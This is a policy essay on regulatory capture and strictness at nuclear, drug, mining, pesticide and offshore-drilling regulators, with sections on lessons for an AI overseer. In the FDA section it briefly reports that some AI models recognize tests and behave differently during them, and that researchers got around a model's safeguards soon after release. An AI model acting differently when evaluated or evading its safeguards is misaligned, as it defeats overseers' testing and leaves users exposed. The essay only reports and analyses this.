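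By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is among the best-supported cases of capture. The inquiry identified a known danger, a failure to act on it, and a company that lobbied against stricter rules. But the inquiry can't show that the ministry's place above the regulator caused the failure. The NRC had no parent ministry in 1979 and also ignored a warning. As Carrigan points out, inquiries and reorganizations also tend to follow disasters, so there are no comparable inquiries into mixed-purpose agencies whose plants run safely.

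Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, attached to the environment ministry, with five commissioners. Most of its staff came from the old agency, as at the NRC, but Japan barred them from returning to bodies that promote nuclear power. Parliament also let the authority require old plants to meet new standards, which had been largely optional for them before.

Japan's nuclear regulator has been much stricter since it was separated from promotion after the Fukushima accident. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By early 2026, owners had applied for reviews of 27, the authority had approved 18, and 15 had restarted. The approval for the Tomari 3 reactor in Hokkaido took twelve years. The authority barred Tokyo Electric from running its largest plant between 2021 and 2023 because of security lapses. In November 2024 it formally refused to approve a reactor for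 the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the reorganization, because Japan changed its agency, law and leaders at once, just after a catastrophe that had turned the public against nuclear power. The American case is more helpful because the reorganization came years before the accident and changed rather little, whereas a lot changed after the accident. Probably most of Japan's new strictness came from the accident and the law, while the separate agency and its no-return rule helped to sustain it. Politicians can still narrow what the authority decides. In 2023 the government took away its say over how many years a reactor may run, and one of the five commissioners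 voted against the change.

### The case that the NRC became too strict

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal. If a regulator makes reactors so slow or expensive that utilities burn coal instead, it can cause deaths even though its own safety record looks excellent. There is some evidence of such harm from Japan. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the country closed its reactors discouraged heating in cold weather and led to more deaths than the Fukushima accident itself.

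Critics of the NRC point out that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 reactors that utilities later completed, while only two authorized since then had entered commercial service by 2025. The NRC is less responsible for this decline than the comparison suggests, because for decades few utilities wanted a reactor. The two new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 and then took more than ten years and over $30 billion to build, mainly because of construction and supplier problems.

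The complaint is stronger for new designs. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews of advanced reactors routinely take more than three years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work getting its design certified, and answered about 4,000 requests for information. The company caused some of this work itself by changing important valves during the review, which meant the staff had to redo parts of it. But the rules also assumed large conventional reactors, and staff disagreed about what counted as a "credible" accident.

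The NRC's funding may add to the problem. The agency recovers nearly its whole budget from fees and charges about $318 an hour, so a long review costs the applicant a great deal and the agency very little. Reactor builders generally could not take their fees to another regulator, as thrifts could, which may be one reason that depending on fees did not make the NRC as lenient as the OTS.

### The reverse experiment

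Congress and President Trump have since tried to make the agency less restrictive. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, cut hourly fees for advanced reactors. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not "unnecessarily limit" civilian nuclear energy. This restored a little of the emphasis on promotion that Congress had removed from the regulator's mandate fifty years earlier. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, describes the agency as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

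Trump's executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It also required the agency to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to rewrite its rules by November 2026. A companion order directed the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, to approve some test reactors without an NRC license. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. When government funding lapsed that October, the NRC stopped normal operations except for essential safety tasks and work on the order's reforms.

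The NRC finished its safety review of a reactor in Wyoming for TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, in about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and approved construction in March 2026. But TerraPower applied in 2024, before the order, so the faster review may be due to the ADVANCE Act, a well-prepared application or the staff's own efforts. The NRC has also completed a separate set of rules for advanced reactors. Dave and colleagues doubt that new rules alone will be enough, because applicants and staff will still trade thousands of documents by hand. They propose having AI agents do much of the exchange, which they estimate would cut a 42-month review to 15 months.

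There are no safety results yet. No new commercial reactor approved under the 18-month limit was running by late 2026, and serious accidents are so rare that even a large increase in risk might not show for decades. In the meantime, two signs worth watching are how often the NRC refuses or sends back an application and whether the safety advisers' objections change decisions, which they failed to do in 1956.

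The nuclear case supports the rival claim on one point. Wellock and Boyle (2025) note in *Atomic Fission*, a history of the AEC's breakup, that the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. It kept its name, its statute and much of its staff, but its priorities still changed quickly once Congress and the president agreed that they should.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

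Several people have proposed an AI agency modeled on the NRC. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of the similarities it found concern the stakes: large benefits, large dangers and rivalry between great powers. The AEC's early years suggest a closer similarity. Its officials worried that safety rules would let a foreign rival take the lead, and people in Washington now say the same about AI. Utilities also ordered reactors five times larger than any they had run, much as AI developers train ever larger models without being sure how the next one will behave.

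AI may also have an equivalent of the NRC's "generic" problems. All frontier models share some weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. An overseer could easily decide that a flaw common to all models is no reason to hold back any one of them, and then no developer would have to fix it.

AI differs greatly from nuclear technology. Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing them: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the risks, and it changes quickly. She thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

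Nuclear regulation probably fits AI worst on timing. Reactors stand in one place for forty years or more, and an inspector can have an office there. Even an 18-month review, which reformers consider fast, would take longer than many frontier models stay in use, so a license for each model would have to rest on days or weeks of testing. Developers could also copy a model to another country in hours.

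The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited some 1,900 people from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had spent two decades building and testing reactors. Many of them knew the reactors well, but they also brought the AEC's old habits with them. The US government has no comparable group of AI experts to transfer to a new overseer, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is so small.

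## Why is the drug regulator strict, and did industry fees soften it?

American nuclear regulation became much stricter after an accident. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also owes its main powers to disasters, but it has kept a reputation for caution for more than sixty years, under presidents of both parties. Since 1992 drug companies have paid for a growing share of its work, so its record is a good test of whether industry money softens a strict agency.

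### How the FDA gained the power to refuse a drug

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed about 100 people. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had broken the law only by calling a product without alcohol an "elixir". Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the drug could go on sale. *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, counts more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years.

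In September 1960 an application for thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had worked at the FDA for a month. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors often prescribed for morning sickness, and it was already on sale in about two dozen countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety consisted mostly of anecdotes. Each time the company sent more evidence, she ruled the application still incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period.

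By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to birth defects, and thousands of children had been born with missing or shortened limbs. The company had meanwhile given the drug to about 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* attributes 17 such births in the United States to the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been working since 1959 on a bill mostly about drug prices and advertising. After thalidomide, he added safety provisions drafted by the FDA, and both houses passed the bill unanimously in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, with controlled studies to show that it worked. They also had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could sell a drug if the agency didn't respond to their application. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide,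 but there was no consequence for missing the deadline, and decisions often took years.

Kelsey was strict under a law that favored the company, which is some evidence that a statute alone doesn't determine how an agency behaves. But she was one official, and a colleague might have let the 60 days run out. The law mattered too, since several of the countries that sold thalidomide had no official reviewing new drugs who could have objected.

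### Why reputation makes officials cautious

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. An agency that doctors, scientists and the public trust can resist a hostile congressional committee or a large company. Drug companies follow the FDA's informal advice on how to run trials because they will need its approval later. "People believe that the agency has kept them safe," Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette ("Peering into gearworks of FDA," 2010).

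Reputation also limits what officials dare to do. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962 for refusing to approve thalidomide, and that refusal became the agency's most famous success. An official who approved a similarly harmful drug would damage the reputation that gives the agency its power.

This helps explain why the FDA did not turn out as Stigler's theory of regulation would suggest. Besides drug companies, the agency's clientele includes doctors, researchers and patient groups who notice its mistakes. *Regulating by Repute*, a law review essay on the book, treats it as an answer to scholars who think industry will corrupt any regulator.

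The theory is hard to test because a concern for reputation could explain almost any decision. It could explain why the FDA refuses a drug, to protect its reputation for vigilance, or why it approves a cancer drug quickly, to protect its reputation for compassion. Carpenter also said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010) that it is a mistake to see the agency as a monolith, because its officials disagree sharply with one another.

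Large companies get their drugs approved faster than small ones, mostly because reviewers move faster with firms whose earlier applications they know. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) found this pattern in 766 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. The effect grew when two firms merged. The FDA also favored the first drugs for a disease. Large firms' advantage can look like capture, but none of these findings requires anyone to have influenced the agency improperly. Even so, a newcomer with an equally good drug has to wait longer.

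### Who gets the blame

The victims of a harmful drug are easier to find than the patients who would have benefited from a delayed one. The effect on a reviewer's decision is easy to work out. Suppose she thinks that a drug has a probability p of being dangerous. If she approves a dangerous drug, she suffers blame B, and if she holds back a good one, she suffers blame b. She will approve only if

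pB < (1 − p)b, or p < b/(B + b).

Suppose the two mistakes would do patients equal harm. If they also drew equal blame, she would approve any drug that was more likely to be good than dangerous. If approving a dangerous drug drew nine times as much blame as holding back a good one, she would approve only when the chance of danger was below 10 percent. She would then hold back a drug with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, although approving such drugs would do more good than harm on average.

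The ratio of B to b can change. In October 1988, about 1,000 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest slow approvals. They were identifiable people who might die while they waited, and the press photographed them. The agency set up faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases, and Congress soon took up the speed of drug reviews in general.

### The bargain of 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for others, which was cut to ten after 1997. The fee for a full application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*.

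A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot switch to another American drug regulator, as a thrift could switch bank regulators. But the fees depend on the industry's goodwill. Congress has to renew the program every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its goals with the companies. If the FDA missed those goals badly, it could lose the money that pays many of its reviewers.

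By 2006, industry fees supplied 42.5 percent of the FDA drug center's budget, according to the National Academies. Most of the added staff had gone to speeding up reviews, and far fewer to watching for dangers once a drug was on sale.

The deadline makes delay visible, so the reviewer now also weighs the penalty for missing it, d. She approves if pB < (1 − p)b + d, or when p is below (b + d)/(B + b). With B at 9, b at 1 and d at 2, her limit rises from 10 percent to 30 percent. This overstates the pressure to approve, because she can also meet the deadline by refusing the drug.

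The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

### Was it the fees or the staff?

Carpenter and co-authors (2003) used 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 to try to separate the effect of the fees from the effect of the staff they paid for. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. At that rate, about 420 more people would account for the whole fall in review times from 33 months to 19. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source.

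The number of reviewers grew rapidly for about five years before the fee law because Congress had given the agency more money. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) quotes one of the researchers, Mark Fendrick, who advised anyone wanting faster reviews to hire more people, and to pay for them some other way if they worried about industry influence.

Fees still paid for many of the reviewers hired after 1992, and Congress might not have paid for them itself. The result counts against the idea that fees sped up reviews by making officials friendlier to companies, but it doesn't show that reviews would have sped up without a fee law. It also doesn't show whether the faster decisions were as good as the slower ones.

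### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of that question in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to turn out to have serious safety problems. One example was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

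The FDA immediately disputed the figures. It could not reproduce them, and Douglas Throckmorton, an official at its drug center, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the center, told CTV News that the center would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

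That July, Carpenter published a correction. He admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and said that many such warnings were missing from the FDA's own records too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005.

| | Drugs | Later warning or withdrawal, original study | Later warning or withdrawal, corrected |
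|---|---|---|---|
| Approved just before a deadline | 88 | 14 percent | 15 percent |
| Approved at other times | 226 | 3 percent | 5 percent |

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so moving a few drugs between groups could change the rates a lot. If four of those 13 had belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent.

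The follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), is more convincing. It first examines when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a jump that did not exist before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the jump came in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth after their deadline moved. It is hard to think of a cause other than the deadline.

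They then compared safety for 337 drugs submitted after the fee law. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and these drugs also had more safety alerts. Their odds of withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, but withdrawals are so rare that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to about 30.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs to reduce this problem, but they could match only on characteristics they had measured. The comparison group contained the drugs that missed their deadlines, which presumably included many of the hardest, so difficulty is a less likely explanation.

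The last weeks of a review are also when officials settle the warnings on the label and hear from outside advisers. FDA staff told the health department's inspector general in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels. Under the deadlines, the agency was less likely to consult its advisory committees before approving a drug. Staff can rush in this way without favoring companies, and the same could happen at an agency funded entirely by taxpayers if Congress gave it the same deadlines.

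Mary Olson found similar evidence when she studied 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and the serious reactions reported in their first two years on sale. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reports of serious reactions and 11 percent more reports of deaths, according to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. Once she accounted for review speed, the fees themselves made little difference.

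### What patients gained

Faster approval also gets good drugs to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years, even assuming that the law caused every safety withdrawal after it passed and that those drugs helped no one.

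The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The estimate of the gains comes from drug sales, converted into years of life, so it depends on whether the drugs people paid for helped them. The 56,000 figure covers only drugs that left the market, not those that stayed on sale with a new warning. And if Congress would have kept hiring reviewers anyway, some of the gain isn't due to the fee law.

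The value of speed also depends on the drug. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a study in which the typical priority drug gave a patient 0.175 more years in full health than existing treatment (about 64 days), while the typical ordinary drug gave 0.007 more (two and a half days). The 2012 study found that rushing before a deadline was about equally risky for both kinds, so a tight deadline is much easier to defend for priority drugs.

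### Too cautious or too lax?

A 1977 essay now on the Cato Institute's website described two camps of FDA critics, one that thought the agency approved drugs too readily and another that thought it rejected them too readily. The author saw no obvious way to decide who was right.

Those who find the FDA too cautious point to the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since then, with little improvement in their quality. New drugs became scarcer in Britain too, so some of the fall had other causes. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed that Americans were getting useful medicines, such as beta blockers for heart disease, years after Europeans. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, blames the officials' incentives more than the law. In *Drug Kingpin*, his review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and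 Technology, he argues that a regulator who is vaguely uneasy about a new product will instinctively delay it, and that colleagues will think better of him for it.

Critics who think the FDA is too lax point to the exceptions it makes. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved since 1980 had used a faster route or a special designation. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, and prove the benefit to patients later. In 2021 the FDA used this route to approve Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside experts. Its maker discontinued it in 2024. In defense of the program, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that later trials confirm the benefit in the vast majority of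 cases, after a median of 3.2 years, and argues that a few failures are to be expected when very sick patients get help early.

The FDA may ask too much of a promising treatment for a fatal disease and too little of one more painkiller. Critics who call it too strict and critics who call it too lenient can therefore both be right, and its average strictness isn't very informative.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

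In April 2025 the Trump administration cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, more than one in six. The health department said it had spared drug reviewers. But the division that answered doctors' and the public's questions about drug safety lost 75 to 90 percent of its staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, an article on drugs that damage the heart.

The fee for a full application rose to nearly $4.7 million for the year that began in October 2025. The current fee program runs until September 2027, and the FDA began negotiating the next one with industry in 2025. As a safeguard, Congress designed the fees so that the FDA may collect them only if ordinary government funding for drug reviews stays above a minimum.

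In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher that would shorten reviews of drugs serving national priorities from ten or twelve months to one or two. That November, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for weight-loss drugs on the day they agreed with the White House to cut prices. Richard Pazdur, a veteran regulator of cancer drugs, took over the agency's drug center a few days later. He retired within weeks, reportedly after questioning whether the voucher program was legal. In January 2026 Reuters reported that reviewers had delayed decisions on two of the voucher drugs over doubts about safety or effectiveness. The following month the agency's leaders said that one strong trial, rather than two, would normally be enough for approval.

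It will take years to see whether the faster approvals are less safe. The fee law and the basic statute had not changed, so the new speed came from the agency's leaders and the White House. That supports the rival claim that enforcement depends on who holds power. The delays to the two drugs suggest that some of the agency's old caution survives among its reviewers.

### What carries over to AI

Carpenter and Carson Ezell took up the comparison in their 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They defined approval regulation as a government license that depends on experiments the developer must carry out to a minimum standard, and concluded that a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define when a developer keeps changing a model and other companies build on it. Nobody knows enough about some of the possible harms to estimate their probability, and the harms might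 spread beyond the product's users. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has examined which of the FDA's powers an AI agency would need. It gives most weight to the power to keep a drug off the market, since a company that cannot market its drug to doctors cannot sell it. No US agency has such a power over AI, and it would be hard to decide where it should apply, since a rule for every company that builds AI for its own use would cover retailers such as Walmart.

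AI models are also harder to test than drugs. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model should not carry over to the next. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it, which a drug cannot do. The FDA already regulates AI in medical devices and had authorized more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. Rost rates its accountability as strong, though the ratings are one person's judgment. Most of these devices do a single narrow job, such as reading scans, and none of them used generative AI.

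The asymmetry of blame may not carry over to AI. Thalidomide caused a rare and unmistakable injury, so doctors traced it quickly. Vioxx caused more heart attacks among people who might have had one anyway, and it stayed on sale for five years. Most harm from AI models would probably be similarly hard to trace. If a hacker steals a hospital's records, the hospital will seldom learn which model the hacker used or whether he could have done it without the model, so the official who approved the model might never be blamed.

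The people who lose from a delay could be easier to see in AI than in medicine. A developer can say how much money it loses each week, and its allies can warn that a foreign rival is catching up. The losses are even more visible when people lose a model they already use. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two models offline in June 2026, a customer sued within two weeks. If a harmful release drew only twice as much blame as a needless delay, the reviewer in the earlier calculation would accept a 33 percent chance of danger rather than 10 percent. A single catastrophe clearly traced to one model would quickly increase the blame for harmful releases, as thalidomide did for drugs.

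So legislators can't count on a new AI agency becoming as cautious as the FDA on its own. Laws such as New York's and California's, which require developers to report serious incidents, could help by connecting harms to particular models. To build the kind of reputation that protected the FDA, the overseer would also have to publish its findings about particular models, which the US testing center no longer does.

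Under the June 2026 order, developers give the government access for up to 30 days, while the FDA allows six months to review its most urgent drugs. Evaluators with so little time will probably make many of their decisions in the last few days, when a doubtful result is hardest to recheck. It therefore matters a lot what happens if time runs out, and the AI proposals differ on this.

If AI developers paid for their regulator, the drug evidence suggests that the money would be less of a concern than what the agency promised in return. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA reports to companies on how it spends their fees and meets with them far more often than with the public. For AI, Congress could set the fees and review times itself, without a negotiation every five years. It could also reserve part of the fees for checking models after release, which the drug program neglected to do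 for drugs in its early years. Such checks may matter even more for AI, since researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards within days of its release, after weeks of testing had missed it.

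## Does moving a duty to another agency change enforcement?

The Food and Drug Administration was part of the Agriculture Department until 1940, when President Franklin Roosevelt moved it to a new agency that also ran Social Security. Nobody knows whether it would have refused to approve thalidomide if it had stayed in a department that mainly served farmers. Four later changes provide better evidence about enforcement. In three, a safety duty moved to a different agency or bureau, and in the fourth, Congress took away an agency's duty to promote the industry it regulated.

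| Duty | Old home | New home | What else changed at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Agriculture Department | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), December 1970 | Court orders on DDT; a stronger law in 1972 |
| Mine safety | Interior Department | Labor Department, March 1978 | A stronger law that covered all mines |
| Offshore drilling | Minerals Management Service, in Interior | Separate safety bureau, also in Interior, October 2011 | New drilling rules and more money |
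| Aviation | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also promoted flying | The same agency, without the promotional duty, October 1996 | Very little |

### Pesticides

From 1947, companies had to register a pesticide with the Agriculture Department before selling it across state lines. In 1968 Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the department had referred no violators for prosecution in 13 years, not even repeat offenders. The law was partly to blame, since until 1964 a company could insist on registration over the department's objections. But the department had also approved products that federal health officials thought unsafe.

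The Department of Agriculture had started to tighten pesticide regulation before it lost that responsibility. In November 1969, under pressure from environmental groups, it moved to cancel some uses of the insecticide DDT. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the department's pesticide office and its staff in December 1970. A month later, a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to begin canceling the remaining uses.

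The hearing that followed lasted seven months, and the Agriculture Department took the manufacturers' side. In April 1972 the hearing examiner concluded that the benefits of DDT's essential uses outweighed the risks. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, overruled him in June and banned nearly all remaining uses, most of them on cotton.

The DDT case is very close to an ideal test, because the old agency and the EPA took opposite sides on the same chemical, with the same evidence, under the same statute. The court order cannot explain the ban, since it required the EPA only to start the cancellation process. But this was one decision by one administrator, made when the public had turned against DDT and American use had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to under 12 million.

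One drawback of the DDT ban was that methyl parathion, a substitute used on cotton, is much more poisonous to the people who handle it. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban by six months partly so that farmers could learn to use methyl parathion safely.

The EPA suspended most uses of several other pesticides in the next few years, but its later record was weaker. In 1972 Congress told it to re-examine the older products it had inherited. By 1986 it had not fully reassessed any of their roughly 600 active ingredients. The agriculture committees in Congress still wrote pesticide law, and from 1975 they made the EPA consult the Agriculture Department before canceling a product. Moving the duty to the EPA had brought new leaders and a new staff culture, but the agency still had to deal with some of the old clientele.

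### Mine safety

The Interior Department's Bureau of Mines inspected coal mines and also worked to help the industry produce more. After an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, Congress passed a much stricter coal law in 1969 that required at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year and made fines compulsory. In 1973 Interior moved its inspectors from the bureau to a separate enforcement agency within the department.

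In March 1976, two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 26 people, including three federal inspectors. Congress then passed a 1977 law that moved federal mine inspectors to the Labor Department, whose clientele includes labor unions. The law also brought metal and stone mines under stricter rules, required safety training and set up an independent commission to hear appeals.

If the new home had made a large difference, coal deaths should have fallen faster after the move.

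| Year | Department in charge | Coal miners killed | Deaths per 100,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Interior | 203 | about 150 |
| 1977 | Interior | 139 | about 59 |
| 1981 | Labor | 153 | about 61 |
| 1987 | Labor | 63 | about 36 |

Coal miners' death rate fell by about 60 percent in Interior's last eight years and then hardly changed in the first few years under Labor. In 1980 the political scientists Michael Lewis-Beck and John Alford, who studied several decades of coal deaths, credited the 1969 law with a substantial reduction. Some of the fall had other causes, including a shift towards surface mining, which is safer. The transfer may still have kept the rate from rising again, but the figures give no direct evidence that it did.

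The Labor Department was not always strict either. In 1982, under President Reagan, its mine agency introduced a flat $20 penalty for violations it thought unlikely to cause serious injury. The 1977 law also let inspectors clear miners from an area each time they found another serious violation at a mine with a pattern of them. The agency first used this power in 2011, a year after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. A computer error had kept that mine off the list of mines due for a warning.

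Mine safety is good evidence that the statute and the people in power matter more for enforcement than the agency. The evidence is weaker for metal and stone mines, because their inspectors changed departments just as their rules became stricter.

### Offshore drilling before the spill

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 because the Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, was failing to collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas royalties. The Survey also shared offshore work with the Bureau of Land Management, and a House committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars." The new agency leased offshore tracts, regulated drilling on them and collected the royalties.

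On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS). The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) called the disaster "entirely preventable" and blamed the MMS for failing to rein in BP, which had leased the rig. The national commission on the spill concluded that combining leasing and safety oversight in one agency had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals."

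There was also evidence that staff were improperly close to the industry. The department's inspector general found that nine people in a royalty program had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that inspectors in one Louisiana district had accepted meals and hunting trips.

Carrigan disputes the usual explanation in his dissertation and in *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter on the breakup. The royalty staff worked in Colorado and the offshore staff mostly in Louisiana, with different professions and separate computer systems. Their main problem was sharing too little information, which made it hard to collect the right amount of money. He found little sign that the royalty work had influenced safety inspections.

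Leasing and safety did share a division, so those two jobs could have conflicted. But the division was organized in much the same way from 1982 to 2010, while its priorities changed around 1995. Carrigan traces that change to politicians and the public:

- **Hearings.** From 1982 to 1995 the agency's staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. From 1996 to 2009 there was one, and it was mostly about drilling on land.
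- **Budgets.** Until 1996 Congress cut the safety program by about 2 percent a year and the two programs concerned with leasing and finding oil by 6 to 7 percent. After that it increased the safety program by 2.3 percent a year and the other two by 3.7 percent.
- **Laws.** In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases. In 2006 it told the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year.
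- **Public opinion.** In 1990 Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

This is a good argument because it explains the timing, which a fixed structure cannot do, but it has weaknesses. Companies had spilled only about 121,000 barrels offshore in the 35 years before 2010, so Congress may have held few safety hearings because little seemed wrong. Oil companies also wanted more drilling, and some of what looks like public demand may be the industry's influence on Congress. A separate safety agency might have publicly objected to leasing deep water before anyone knew how to stop a blowout there. Carrigan accepts that a combined division made conflict possible, but mainly doubts that a separate regulator could have resisted such united pressure.

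### Offshore drilling since the breakup

The Interior Department set up a separate revenue office in October 2010 and a year later divided the remaining work between a leasing bureau and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The two bureaus continued to share a New Orleans office and a computer system. Officials listed 49 points at which one bureau's work depended on the other's, and one official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a question.

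Much else changed at the same time. New rules required outside experts to check well designs and blowout equipment, and required companies to adopt safety plans that had been voluntary. The Obama administration also raised its budget request for the regulator by 36 percent. The new rules probably did more for safety than the reorganization did. The undivided agency could have issued them, and its interim successor did issue them a year before the safety bureau opened.

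Inspection counts are not much help in judging the new bureau because, as the National Academies explain, regulators have long read the offshore law as requiring at least one on-site inspection of every facility each year. Penalties are more informative. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) reports that inspectors in the Gulf routinely found violations between 2000 and September 2011, but fines totaled about $18 million, or roughly $1.5 million a year. Interior was then collecting about $13 billion a year from companies that used public land and waters. For about half of the violations, Interior's database did not record when, or whether, the company had fixed the problem.

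The new bureau does not seem to have punished companies much more than its predecessor did. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau still had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine and was still using investigation procedures from before the spill. In 2011 the bureau had made its environmental staff report to headquarters so that regional managers could not overrule them, but it reversed that change in February 2015. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024), on the removal of old wells and platforms, describes the bureau's citations as essentially warnings and its fines as rare.

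*Analyzing BSEE violation patterns*, an article in the trade magazine *Offshore*, reports that about 20 percent of inspections find a violation and fewer than 1 percent lead to a penalty or criminal case. The 532 penalty cases since 1997 averaged less than $49,000 each. Those penalty figures combine years before and after the breakup, so they cannot show whether enforcement changed.

The split did help safety officials get the attention of the department's political leaders. In *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said that the head of the safety bureau attended regular meetings with them after the split. Before it, safety had mostly come up after an accident. But he thought a combined agency could also give safety regular attention if its leaders wanted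 it to.

That is about to be tested. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The department said the merger would reduce duplication and strengthen oversight, much the same reasons officials gave in 1982. No disaster prompted it, which should make its effects easier to interpret. But the Trump administration is also expanding drilling, starting an offshore mining industry and shrinking the workforce, which could make those effects harder to isolate. The bureaus' full-time staff had fallen from 1,500 to about 1,000 by April, and the administration has proposed cutting it to 874.

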